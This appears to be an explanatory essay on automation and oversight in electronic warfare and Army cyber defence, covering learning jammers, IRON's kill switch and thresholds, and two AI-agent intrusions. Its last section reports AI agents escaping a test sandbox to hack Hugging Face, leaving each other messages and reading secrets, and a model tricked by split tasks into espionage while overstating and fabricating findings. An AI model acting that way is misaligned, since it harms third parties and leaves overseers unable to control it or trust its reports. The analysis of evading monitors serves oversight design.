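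A radar can also compare the change in distance with the speed it measures from the echo's frequency. If an aircraft seems to recede at 300 metres a second but its echo has the frequency of one that is not receding, the echo is obviously fake. The jammer therefore has to shift the frequency at a matching rate, so that the radar's distance and speed measurements move away from the true values together. Even then, the jammer's copies contain small errors of timing and phase that a sophisticated receiver can detect. By the Academy's account, deception rarely defeats a track permanently, but it gains the seconds that the aircraft needs.

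Ten seconds is long enough for a radar operator to intervene, but human oversight can still fail because the operator's display shows the same false distance that the radar has measured. To notice the deception, the operator would need a second source, such as a camera or a radar in another place. A jammer can also use up the operator's time by filling the screen with false aircraft, since someone has to work out which of a dozen is real.

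### Stored libraries and systems that learn

A jammer has to recognise a radar before it can choose how to deceive it. Airborne systems have traditionally done this with a library of known radars and a prepared response to each. In the US Air Force, the library is part of a mission data file, which also helps an aircraft such as the F-35 tell friend from foe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. In flight, the system measures a signal, looks it up and uses the response that people chose in advance.

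A jammer that looks up its countermeasures in a library of known radars works badly against a radar that is missing from the library or that software can give a new waveform. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures project to deal with such radars. The planned system would pick an unknown radar out of the surrounding signals, work out what threat it posed, and devise and transmit a countermeasure. It would then judge from the radar's observable behaviour whether the countermeasure had worked. This would let the jammer learn, by keeping countermeasures that seem to work and dropping those that don't. In 2016 the project was still in development, and BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) announced another $13.3 million for it.

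A sister project, DARPA's *BLADE* (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare), applied the same idea to enemy radio communications. It was meant to replace slow laboratory work on countermeasures with learning in the field. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA program manager, told the military communications association AFCEA that such systems would observe an opponent's equipment, characterise it and devise a countermeasure in real time. DARPA now lists BLADE as complete, which means the research has ended but doesn't show whether forces are using the result.

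*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, a 2026 paper, describes a radar that learns a jammer's strategy during the contest. Some earlier methods unrealistically assumed that the radar would know in advance what kind of jamming it would face. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cai, Han and colleagues trained a program to decide quickly where to place radars that face jamming. Two of the paper's five authors work for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company. In Europe, the company Helsing has announced an autonomous aircraft for electronic attack, as reported in Military Embedded Systems' *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*.

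Research papers and company announcements are weak evidence of what forces use in combat. The US Air Force's public accounts of its own operations mostly describe people updating libraries faster.

### Updating the library

People can add evidence to this process that does not come from the signal, as a case from 2022 shows. That February, F-35s from Utah deployed to Germany and began mapping the air defences of Eastern Europe. Their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, later told Air Force Times, in an article that Defense News (2023) carried, that the jet had failed to identify a Russian-made SA-20 missile system. According to intelligence reports, an SA-20 was there, and Andrle was sure of it. He thought it might have been operating in a war reserve mode, a way of transmitting that a military avoids in peacetime so that nobody can record it. The F-35 flagged the object as unknown, and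 because troops had other evidence about the site, they were able to update the data and load it back into the jet.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's May 2020 doctrine on electromagnetic spectrum operations divides such an update into four phases. Staff determine what has changed in the enemy's signals, decide how to respond, create the change and install it. The doctrine describes validation as the most important step of the first phase. Analysts have to rule out errors from their own sensors or reporting system, then judge whether the enemy's equipment has gained a new capability or is probably malfunctioning. The published steps do not mention that the enemy might have sent an odd signal on purpose to provoke a useless update.

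Commanders usually consider responding with a change of tactics first, such as avoiding the radar, because it is quicker than changing the software. If programmers change the software, they test it in simulations, on a bench or on a range before units receive it. At each of these stages, a person can review the change and reject it before any aircraft depends on it.

The Air Force has been trying to shorten the process. It could take weeks or months during the Cold War but now has to take days or even hours, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). Colonel Joshua Koslov of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which does this work, had earlier told Breaking Defense that the F-15 and B-52 received updates every three months and that the goal was three hours. In those three hours, a front-line unit would have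 to send in its data, people and software would have to analyse the data and prepare new files for several types of aircraft, and the wing would have to send the files out.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Colonel Larry Fenner, who took command of the wing in July 2024, also wanted fixes in the field in under three hours. At a trade show that December, he looked for tools to automate more of the process and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was "not sold yet". By September 2025, the wing had halved the time for some updates. Even if an update took only three hours, a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second would send 10.8 million pulses before it arrived. Reviewers can approve the library in that time, but they can't approve each exchange in which a jammer uses it.

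Faster updates may also leave less time for checking. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a trial process in which a squadron uses a "Mission Data Risk Matrix" to balance speed against technical review and to tell commanders how much risk they are accepting. Under this process, a commander at least knowingly accepts a less thorough check, whereas nobody at Knight Capital had decided that the eighth server could go without a second person's check.

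### Permission to transmit

People also decide in advance when equipment may transmit. In the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, rules of engagement and a list of restricted frequencies form something close to an action envelope. The list has three categories. Forces must never deliberately jam "taboo" frequencies, which include international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies are those that friendly forces need for a particular operation. "Guarded" frequencies are enemy frequencies that friendly forces are listening to. Before anyone jams a guarded frequency, a commander must weigh the gain against the intelligence that the listeners would lose, much as Masterman's colleagues weighed each true report before releasing it.

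Self-protection takes priority over all these controls. Any other rule would be hard to defend, since a crew with a missile approaching cannot wait for permission. But this exception matters greatly for automatic systems, because a machine may be the one to judge that the aircraft is in danger, and an enemy who can imitate a missile radar might trigger that judgement. The aircraft would then reveal its jamming signals, and could disrupt its own side's listening, in response to a threat that did not exist.

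Provoking an opponent's equipment into transmitting is an ordinary way to collect intelligence. Under the same doctrine, planners can stimulate an enemy's air defences to map them. War reserve modes defend against this because the enemy can only record what the radar transmits. Once such a mode is revealed, that cannot be undone. If a radar selects its own waveforms, designers therefore need to make the reserve modes inaccessible to it until a commander releases them. Otherwise, a program looking for the best response to an unfamiliar jammer could reveal a reserve mode in peacetime.

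Senior US officials do not have to approve every such system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior approval for most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts autonomous systems that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force" against equipment, and an earlier version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the department should update its definitions. The exemption makes sense for blinding a radar for a few seconds, but it is less convincing if this is the first move in a crisis, because the radar's owners may take it as preparation for an attack.

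### Studying the recordings

After a flight, analysts can compare what the equipment recorded with what it should have recognised. During the US Air Force exercise Bamboo Eagle 25-1, engineers gathered recordings from several aircraft at different levels of secrecy, converted them to a common format and analysed them in one place. Smith reports in *350th SWW assesses EW integration, data at Bamboo Eagle 25-1* that this helps them find discrepancies and correct mission data. Engineers may be unable to tell a new enemy signal from a faulty receiver using a single recording, but a fault is unlikely if several aircraft of different types recorded the same thing.

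This form of review depends on knowing what the equipment was programmed to do. With a stored library, every aircraft that carries the same file should respond to the same signal in the same way, so a difference suggests a fault. Two jammers that learn may start the day identical and respond differently by evening because they encountered different radars. To explain a response, engineers would need a record of the signals the jammer received and what it had learned by then. They would also need to know whether what one jammer learned is safe to copy to other aircraft.

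Testing before use loses some of its value for the same reason. The Pentagon's directive requires tests to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against opponents who adapt, and further testing when the system changes. Staff can test a new mission data file before sending it out, but not a change the jammer makes during an engagement. They can limit the damage by restricting the jammer to responses already tested, or by restoring the approved version after each flight. Both measures give up part of the advantage of learning, particularly against a radar that none of the tested responses can fool.

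### Teaching an opponent false lessons

An opponent who knows that a system learns can try to influence what it learns. Suppose a radar can use either of two frequencies and a jammer can cover only one of them at a time. If the radar picks a frequency at random for each pulse, the jammer will hit about half the pulses, whichever frequency it covers. But if the jammer covers the first frequency 70 per cent of the time, a radar that has learned this will stay on the second and lose only about 30 pulses in 100 instead of 50.

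The jammer may have created that habit on purpose. If it switches to the second frequency after 100 pulses and stays there, it hits every pulse until the radar changes its choice. Just 40 such pulses cancel what the radar gained by learning. At 1,000 pulses a second, the whole exchange lasts 0.14 seconds. The jammer can also choose when to switch, and might wait until a missile is about to arrive, when losing a pulse would do the most harm.

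A radar can mislead a learning jammer in a similar way, by pretending that a countermeasure has worked. Suppose a jammer has two techniques: A actually breaks the radar's track 20 per cent of the time, and B 70 per cent. The radar's owners program it to act, in peacetime encounters, as if it had lost the aircraft whenever the jammer uses A. After ten trials of each, the jammer has recorded ten successes for A and about seven for B, so it selects A. In wartime the radar stops pretending, and A fails 80 per cent of the time.

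A radar risks little by pretending to be jammed in peacetime. In combat, it would have to give up a track it needs unless another sensor could follow the aircraft. The deception also requires some knowledge of how the jammer scores its attempts. Jammers are therefore likely to learn false lessons mainly before a war, when both sides have time to experiment and little to lose from missing an aircraft.

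It is unclear how well this would work against real equipment, because data from real engagements are classified. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, a 2026 paper, describes a way of altering signals to fool the trained model in a radar that adapts to its surroundings. Its experiments therefore used simulated signals. The attack also exploits a different weakness, since it makes a trained model misread a signal and does not corrupt what the model learns. A closer parallel is the simulated market that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied, where programs gave up profitable strategies after a few unlucky trades. An opponent who controls the outcomes could cause such bad results deliberately.

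The jammer has less evidence to check against than the British officers who ran the Double-Cross System. They could read decrypted German messages to see whether Berlin believed their agents, but the jammer detects only what the radar transmits, which the radar's owners control. Analysts could test what the jammer has learned against other evidence, such as an intercepted conversation between the radar's operators, before copying it to other aircraft. That could take hours or days, and in the meantime the jammer would have to fly with a lesson that might be false or risk going without a correct one.

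## Automated cyber defence in the US Army

Defenders of a computer network face the same problem of speed as a jammer, but they own the machines they act on, so they can program them, monitor them and, in principle, restore them. The US Army is buying software to block intruders on its networks without waiting for a person. It has published some of the controls it wants, including a kill switch, an undo function and adjustable limits on what the software may do alone.

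### Two precursors

In August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven computer systems looked for flaws in software, repaired their own copies and attacked each other's without human help. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, takes the contest as proof that automatic defence is feasible. However, a system lost points if its repair slowed or broke the program it was protecting, and installing the repair took that program offline for a round. A contestant could therefore score higher by leaving a known flaw alone. Ko gives the practical example of a nuclear power plant, whose software nobody should abruptly shut down to repair.

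Ko separates this kind of defence from "hack-back", in which a system attacks the apparent source of an intrusion. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents, described a hack-back programme code-named MonsterMind to WIRED magazine in 2014. The software would detect an incoming attack and automatically fire back, according to the passage quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent third countries, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the NSA might then hit a Russian hospital. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* adds that such a programme could start a war by accident.

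MonsterMind may never have operated. WIRED's article, which Infowarrior reposted as *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, said it was unclear whether the program existed, and Snowden said only that it was in development when he left. The objection holds either way, because intelligence services route their operations through other people's computers. In *NSA/GCHQ/CSEC Infecting Innocent Computers Worldwide*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes leaked slides showing British and Canadian agencies searching for strangers' machines to use as relays and storing the candidates in a database.

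### From a tabletop exercise to a contract

On 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise on cyber defence. Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the security firm CrowdStrike. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the scenario as a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an opponent used AI to launch continuous attacks that adapted to the Army's defences faster than people could respond.

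Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the event as closer to a seminar than a simulation. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and officers asked questions. The exercise therefore produced opinions about automated defence, many of them from companies that sell it, but no measurements of it. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that participants also discussed how to lure and manipulate an opponent's AI agents, and which processes the Army could eventually automate completely.

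Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told reporters afterwards that it was "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster when AI tools find flaws faster than people can fix them. Patching was already slow in 2018, when, according to Ko, a system with a known flaw took an average of 39 days to patch. Eubank left with 19 points to work on, none of them a product. The most important was the command's need for a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much agents may do on their own in different circumstances, with more freedom in wartime.

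The exercise led to three projects, which Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, outlined in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Project Griffin would automate the response to an intrusion. A second project would let an existing detection tool, Panoptic Junction, act on what it finds, and might add agents that deceive intruders. The third would use agents to test the security of the Army's networks and suppliers.

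The Army invited bids for Griffin in August 2026 and received more than 100. In October it selected Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). Nobody has published results yet, so the public can examine only what the Army asked for.

### What IRON may do, and how a person can stop it

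Griffin's core is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. *Army seeks Project Griffin*, from Intelligence Community News, reproduces the solicitation's summary of how IRON should work. Sensors across the Army's network send IRON security alerts in near real time. IRON analyses the alerts' context and separates real threats from false positives. When hostile or unusual behaviour meets a set threshold, IRON orders a response through a "policy enforcement point", a security tool that can carry out the order. It opens or updates a service ticket for every action to provide a complete audit trail.

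According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Microsoft's Defender antivirus is one possible enforcement point. The commands fall under seven functions "for now", ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. The summary also mentions isolating hosts, or cutting them off from the network.

The seven functions are the limits of an action envelope. Within those limits, administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit "confidence thresholds" that determine the level of response. For example, an administrator might let the software open a ticket when it is 70 per cent confident of an attack, block an address for ten minutes at 90 per cent, and isolate a computer at 99 per cent. Whoever chooses those thresholds is over the loop, making a decision once that the software will apply thousands of times.

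With the Army's existing tools, people decide how to respond to a cyber threat. DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes an AI addition to the Army's main platform for cyber defence data that finds the threat, after which a soldier assesses it and decides how to intercept it. IRON is meant to assess the threat and decide how to intercept it as well. Pugh said it would do so "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

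If something goes wrong, a "master kill switch" must be able to stop pending higher-tier autonomous actions within seconds, and an undo function must be able to reverse commands that IRON has already triggered. As DefenseScoop describes it, the switch would not necessarily stop a stream of small, low-tier actions, which could together do a lot of damage.

The switch's response time also starts only when someone presses it. Suppose IRON issues 20 commands a second and an operator needs two minutes to notice a fault and decide that it is serious. IRON will have issued 2,400 commands by then, and a switch that takes three seconds to work adds only 60 more. A faster switch would therefore help much less than an alarm that shortens the two minutes, or a written rule, which Knight Capital's staff did not have, for when the operator should press the switch without asking anyone.

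### Ten attacks among ten million events

How well a confidence threshold works depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the sensors record 10 million events a day, of which 10 belong to real attacks. A detector catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless events. The expected numbers of alarms are

true alarms = 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000

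Even if a detector misjudges only one harmless event in a thousand, intrusions can be so rare that only about one alarm in a thousand is real. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, and it applies to any search for something rare.

It also affects what "99 per cent sure" means. Suppose a supplier tests the same detector on 10,000 events, half of them attacks. It raises 4,950 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99.9 per cent of its alarms are correct. Software that learned its confidence from this test would report 99.9 per cent certainty in its alarms on the Army's network, where 99.9 per cent of them are false. With the isolation threshold at 99 per cent, it could cut off thousands of healthy computers on its first day. Administrators can discover this beforehand by running the software on live traffic with its commands disconnected and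 counting the computers it would have isolated.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in a million. Adding a second detector with the same error rates as the first would also make half the alarms real if their mistakes were independent, because only about 10 attack events and 10 harmless ones would be flagged by both. But detectors tend to make the same mistakes. A system administrator who works at night with unusual tools looks like an intruder to most of them. If the second detector repeats just one in ten of the first one's mistakes, 1,000 false alarms remain. Using a language model for the second check also costs money for every alert it reads, and Army officials have warned bidders that they will not accept high running costs.

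A real intrusion usually leaves more than one trace, so a defender can wait for several before acting. Waiting improves accuracy but gives the intruder more time, which the Army wants to avoid.

Better detection would make automatic responses safer and human review practical again. At three minutes each, 10,000 alarms a day would occupy the 63 reviewers calculated earlier, but one person could review 20 a day in an hour. Each decision would still take three minutes, which may be acceptable before isolating an important server but not before blocking a program that is already copying files.

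### Provoking the defence

Automatic blocking also lets an opponent trick the Army into cutting off its own machines. The opponent sends traffic that looks like an obvious attack and forges the sender's address to make it appear to come from a supply depot's server. The detector correctly recognises the attack pattern, and the firewall then blocks the depot's server.

Forging the source of traffic doesn't always work, because many connections require the two computers to exchange replies first. An opponent who has taken over some of the Army's computers doesn't need forgery. They can launch an easily detected attack from the computer the Army would miss most, so that the automated defence cuts it off. People can do a simple version of this to a colleague by typing the wrong password until the system locks the colleague's account.

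An attacker can cause a lot of disruption with little effort. If each provocation takes one second and each block lasts ten minutes, one attacking computer can keep 600 addresses blocked at once.

The Army could list machines that the software must never block, much as its planners list taboo frequencies that nobody may jam, but an intruder who got into a listed machine would be safe from automatic blocking. The Army could instead use a circuit breaker that hands decisions to people after, say, 200 blocks in an hour. An opponent who knew the number could use up the 200 blocks in a little over three minutes and then begin the real attack. It would probably be better to let the software block unknown outside addresses freely but require a person's approval before it blocks any of a short list of essential machines. The opponent could still trigger a request for approval, but an officer who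 knows that a depot is expecting a shipment might see that the alarm makes no sense.

A more patient opponent could manipulate the administrators by triggering harmless alarms for weeks. The administrators would then have good reason to raise the confidence threshold, and a real attack could stay below it. The audit trail would show no software error, only that the administrators had changed a setting because of the evidence they had.

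Blocking an intruder within seconds also reveals that the Army can detect the tool the intruder used, and the intruder can then try another. The British officers who ran the Double-Cross System preferred controlling a spy to arresting him partly for such reasons, and a network defender may likewise learn more by watching an intruder than by blocking one. Pugh has said that the Army wants tools to "detect, divert and deceive" attackers. The choice between blocking and watching depends on what the intruder could reach in the meantime and what the Army hopes to learn, which a confidence threshold does not measure.

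Adversaries may target the agents themselves. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, told companies that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". An agent with authority over firewalls is valuable to an intruder, and an agent built on a language model reads text such as file names and log entries, some of which the intruder can write. Sok called an OpenAI model's intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face a reality check, and pointed out that nobody had intended it.

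### What an undo function is worth

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its security software. A system like IRON could use a tool like Falcon as an enforcement point. Falcon runs in the Windows kernel and starts early so that hostile programs cannot load before it, but this also means that a serious error in Falcon stops the whole computer.

The update contained new descriptions of attack behaviour for Falcon to look for. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, the descriptions used 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first value, it read memory outside the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because it was designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Earlier updates had worked because they set the last field to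 accept anything.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file, but those that had it loaded it at each restart and crashed again, usually before they could download the correction. Some recovered after as many as 15 restarts. On many of the others, a technician had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete one file, after typing in a long key if the disk was encrypted. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes per server, that would take 10,000 hours.

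CrowdStrike thus had a way to undo its update, and used it fairly quickly and correctly. It failed on the crashed machines because an undo command works only if the machine can receive it. One of IRON's functions, a temporary firewall block, is easy to reverse unless it cuts the path the undo command must take. An automatic time limit is safer because the block ends even if no message gets through. Isolating a computer is also reversible if the security software keeps a private link to its control server, as Microsoft's Defender does. A patch that crashes the computer leaves no link for an undo command to use.

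Reversing an automated action, even with no technical faults, does not make up for what people could not do in the meantime. Reconnecting a supply server after an hour does not deliver the orders that units could not place during that hour, and the operations that hospitals postponed in July 2024 were still delayed after their computers came back.

The better time for review was before the update reached everyone. If CrowdStrike had sent it first to one per cent of the affected computers, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would have known within minutes. It has since introduced staged releases for such updates. The Army could require IRON to patch a small group of machines and wait an hour before patching the rest. An hour is short compared with the 39 days that Ko cites, though it could matter if an attacker were already using the flaw. But a firewall block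 delayed by an hour may be useless. The seven functions therefore need separate delays as well as separate confidence thresholds.

### Who carries the risk

In August 2026, Eubank said that a task force of about ten people was building agents for Army Cyber Command's various jobs. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that 17 "agentic mission elements" were among the teams searching the Defense Department's network every day. Eubank said that humans remained responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* quotes him more fully, including his statement that people were "in and on the loop" as the command operated, defended and attacked.

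The statement is clear about who is responsible for the result but less clear about who approves what, since only a person in the loop has to approve each action. According to Eubank, the command trains each agent to the standard for a human in the same job, sends it on a mission with a person watching, and retrains it if it makes a mistake. That works while there are few agents and their tasks are narrow. IRON is meant to respond faster than a human operator can, so if it succeeds, people will mostly be over the loop.

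Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point" and that it would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). A clean record is a reasonable basis for loosening the limits, but it has to be long. If agents complete 1,000 missions without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a run of 1,000 clean missions would occur about one time in twenty. An agent that carried out 1,000 missions a day would then make about three serious errors daily. The record is also little guide to an opponent who has been holding back, as with the radar that is made to look jammed in peacetime.

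The base-rate arithmetic partly supports giving agents more freedom in wartime. If 10,000 of the day's 10 million events are attacks instead of 10, the same detector raises about 9,900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Because roughly half of its alarms are now real, an automatic response that would have been reckless before the war may be sensible.

The danger is in the switch from one setting to the other. An opponent can easily raise the number of attacks with crude attempts that have no chance of success, and so push the Army into its wartime settings, which it has the least experience using, during a crisis that has not become a war. A written continuum would help if it named the officer who may change the setting and made the wider permissions lapse after a few hours unless that officer renewed them. Otherwise, whoever was on duty when the alarms started might make the change.

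### Agents that attack

Army Cyber Command also wants agents for offence. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about a new programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. One document, circulated by the command to potential contractors, calls for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to find and neutralise targets. This is good evidence of the command's aims but little evidence of its capabilities. The aim fits national policy. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House pledges to use AI agents for both "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

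David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it was "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, because AI systems had already attacked targets nobody intended. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so Krueger's opposition is unsurprising. But several AI companies had disclosed that summer that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and Army officials were citing one of those cases as a warning.

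The controls that the Army wants for IRON would be much weaker on an enemy's network. The Army has no enforcement points there through which to reverse a command. A kill switch needs a connection, which an agent deep inside a closed network may not have. The Army would also know far less about which other systems depend on the computer it is disabling, or whether that computer belongs to the enemy.

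An attacker also has less need for speed than a defender, who has to respond when the attack comes. The attacker chooses the moment, so a commander has time to approve the target, the route and the permitted effects before the agent starts. Once inside, the agent may have to move quickly to avoid discovery. Its orders could let it hide or withdraw on its own but still require a person's approval before it disables anything. If it lost its connection, it would have to leave the target alone, and some missions would fail as a result.

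Officials told Axios that the April exercise was about securing the Army's networks, not attacking others, and no public document proposes connecting IRON's detector to ECHOTRIBBLE's agents. If connected, the two would do what Snowden said MonsterMind was meant to do. A false alarm that now might isolate an Army computer for ten minutes could then send an agent into someone else's computer.

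## Two intrusions carried out by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents are programs that use an AI model and tools to plan and carry out tasks with many steps. They did most or all of the work in two publicly documented intrusions. The first was an espionage campaign in 2025, in which people approved only the main steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone directing them. Neither intrusion was a contest between two intelligence services, but the espionage campaign is the best public evidence of how an attacker supervises its agents, and the Hugging Face case shows how long it can take to find out whose agents carried out an intrusion.

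### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious activity on its service. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. It made the case public on 13 November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders got into a handful.

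Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report does not give the evidence. The report's description of how the group worked is better supported, because the group's requests to Claude passed through Anthropic's service.

Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. They explored the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. These tasks cover the collection and processing steps of the intelligence cycle and the beginning of analysis. Anthropic first said that the agents had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is perhaps a thousand times lower, but still far too fast for a person to approve each request.

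### What the operators approved

The group's operators chose the targets and then made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, without trying to approve each request. They decided when the agents could go from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take and keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the results.

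This kind of oversight takes little time. Even if all 30 intrusions had needed six decisions of 20 minutes each, one person could have made them all in 60 hours. The group's operators avoided the impossible task of reviewing every output by approving stages of the work and leaving the individual actions to the agents. They were in the loop for the decision to attack, but only over the loop for the thousands of requests that followed.

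They also seem to have required human approval at sensible points. Exploring a network carefully may go unnoticed, but an attack can alert the target, and nobody can undo that. Unlike a defender, an attacker can usually wait for a person to approve that step.

The operators' oversight was weak because they reviewed findings and recommendations that the agents had written about their own work. An operator who spent ten minutes reviewing the results of four hours' work had two and a half seconds for each minute of that work. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to validate every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

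Some of these errors are easy to find. An operator can try a password, although the attempt may alert the target, and a password that works may be a trap the target planted. A web search may show that a supposedly secret document is public. Omissions are much harder to find. If the agents overlooked a valuable database, their report would look as if the network had no such database, and the operator could discover the omission only by repeating the work.

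Anthropic was also overseeing the agents, without the group's consent. The operators had deceived Claude by claiming to be doing defensive security testing, and had divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, so a reviewer judging one task at a time would have had little reason to object. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. It could stop the agents by closing accounts, and the group had no control over this. An intelligence service can avoid that risk by running a freely available model on its own computers, but then no outside company will notice what its agents are doing.

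### When the Hugging Face intrusion happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in an isolated environment when the agents left it to look for the test's answers, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both models to measure what they could do.

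Early reports disagreed about the dates. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had disclosed exactly when the attack took place. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, citing Reuters, dated the start to around 9 July. OpenAI's later technical report gives the times of many events to the minute, and together with Hugging Face's timeline it settles their order.

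| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The agents reach the public internet |
| 9 | Hugging Face's reconstruction begins, with the agents' activity on an outside machine |
| 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping its tests |
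| 20 | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the intruder |

The reported length of the attack depends on whether it includes the agents' preparation. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of its timeline, which runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, almost four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days preparing on other people's systems. They obtained data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, so they were inside for about 58 hours. Hugging Face's first statement was therefore right that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend.

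SANS, a security training organisation, published an account of the incident by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on it. The post-mortem calls the incident the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack. This is accurate for the attack itself, in which nobody chose the target or approved a step, but people had designed the test, reduced the safeguards and decided to keep running it after several warnings.

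### The warnings at OpenAI

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

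A week later the agents overloaded an internal service, and investigators found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Within about a day, agents had reached the internet. They had also been leaving each other messages since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant this was.

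The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It concerned activity in OpenAI's own network that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores.

Nobody at Knight Capital read the warnings that gave the company its best chance to prevent a disaster, whereas people at OpenAI read the warnings they received and investigated, but misjudged what they found. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, since it happened during later runs, but a fuller investigation at that point would have left two weeks to change the outcome.

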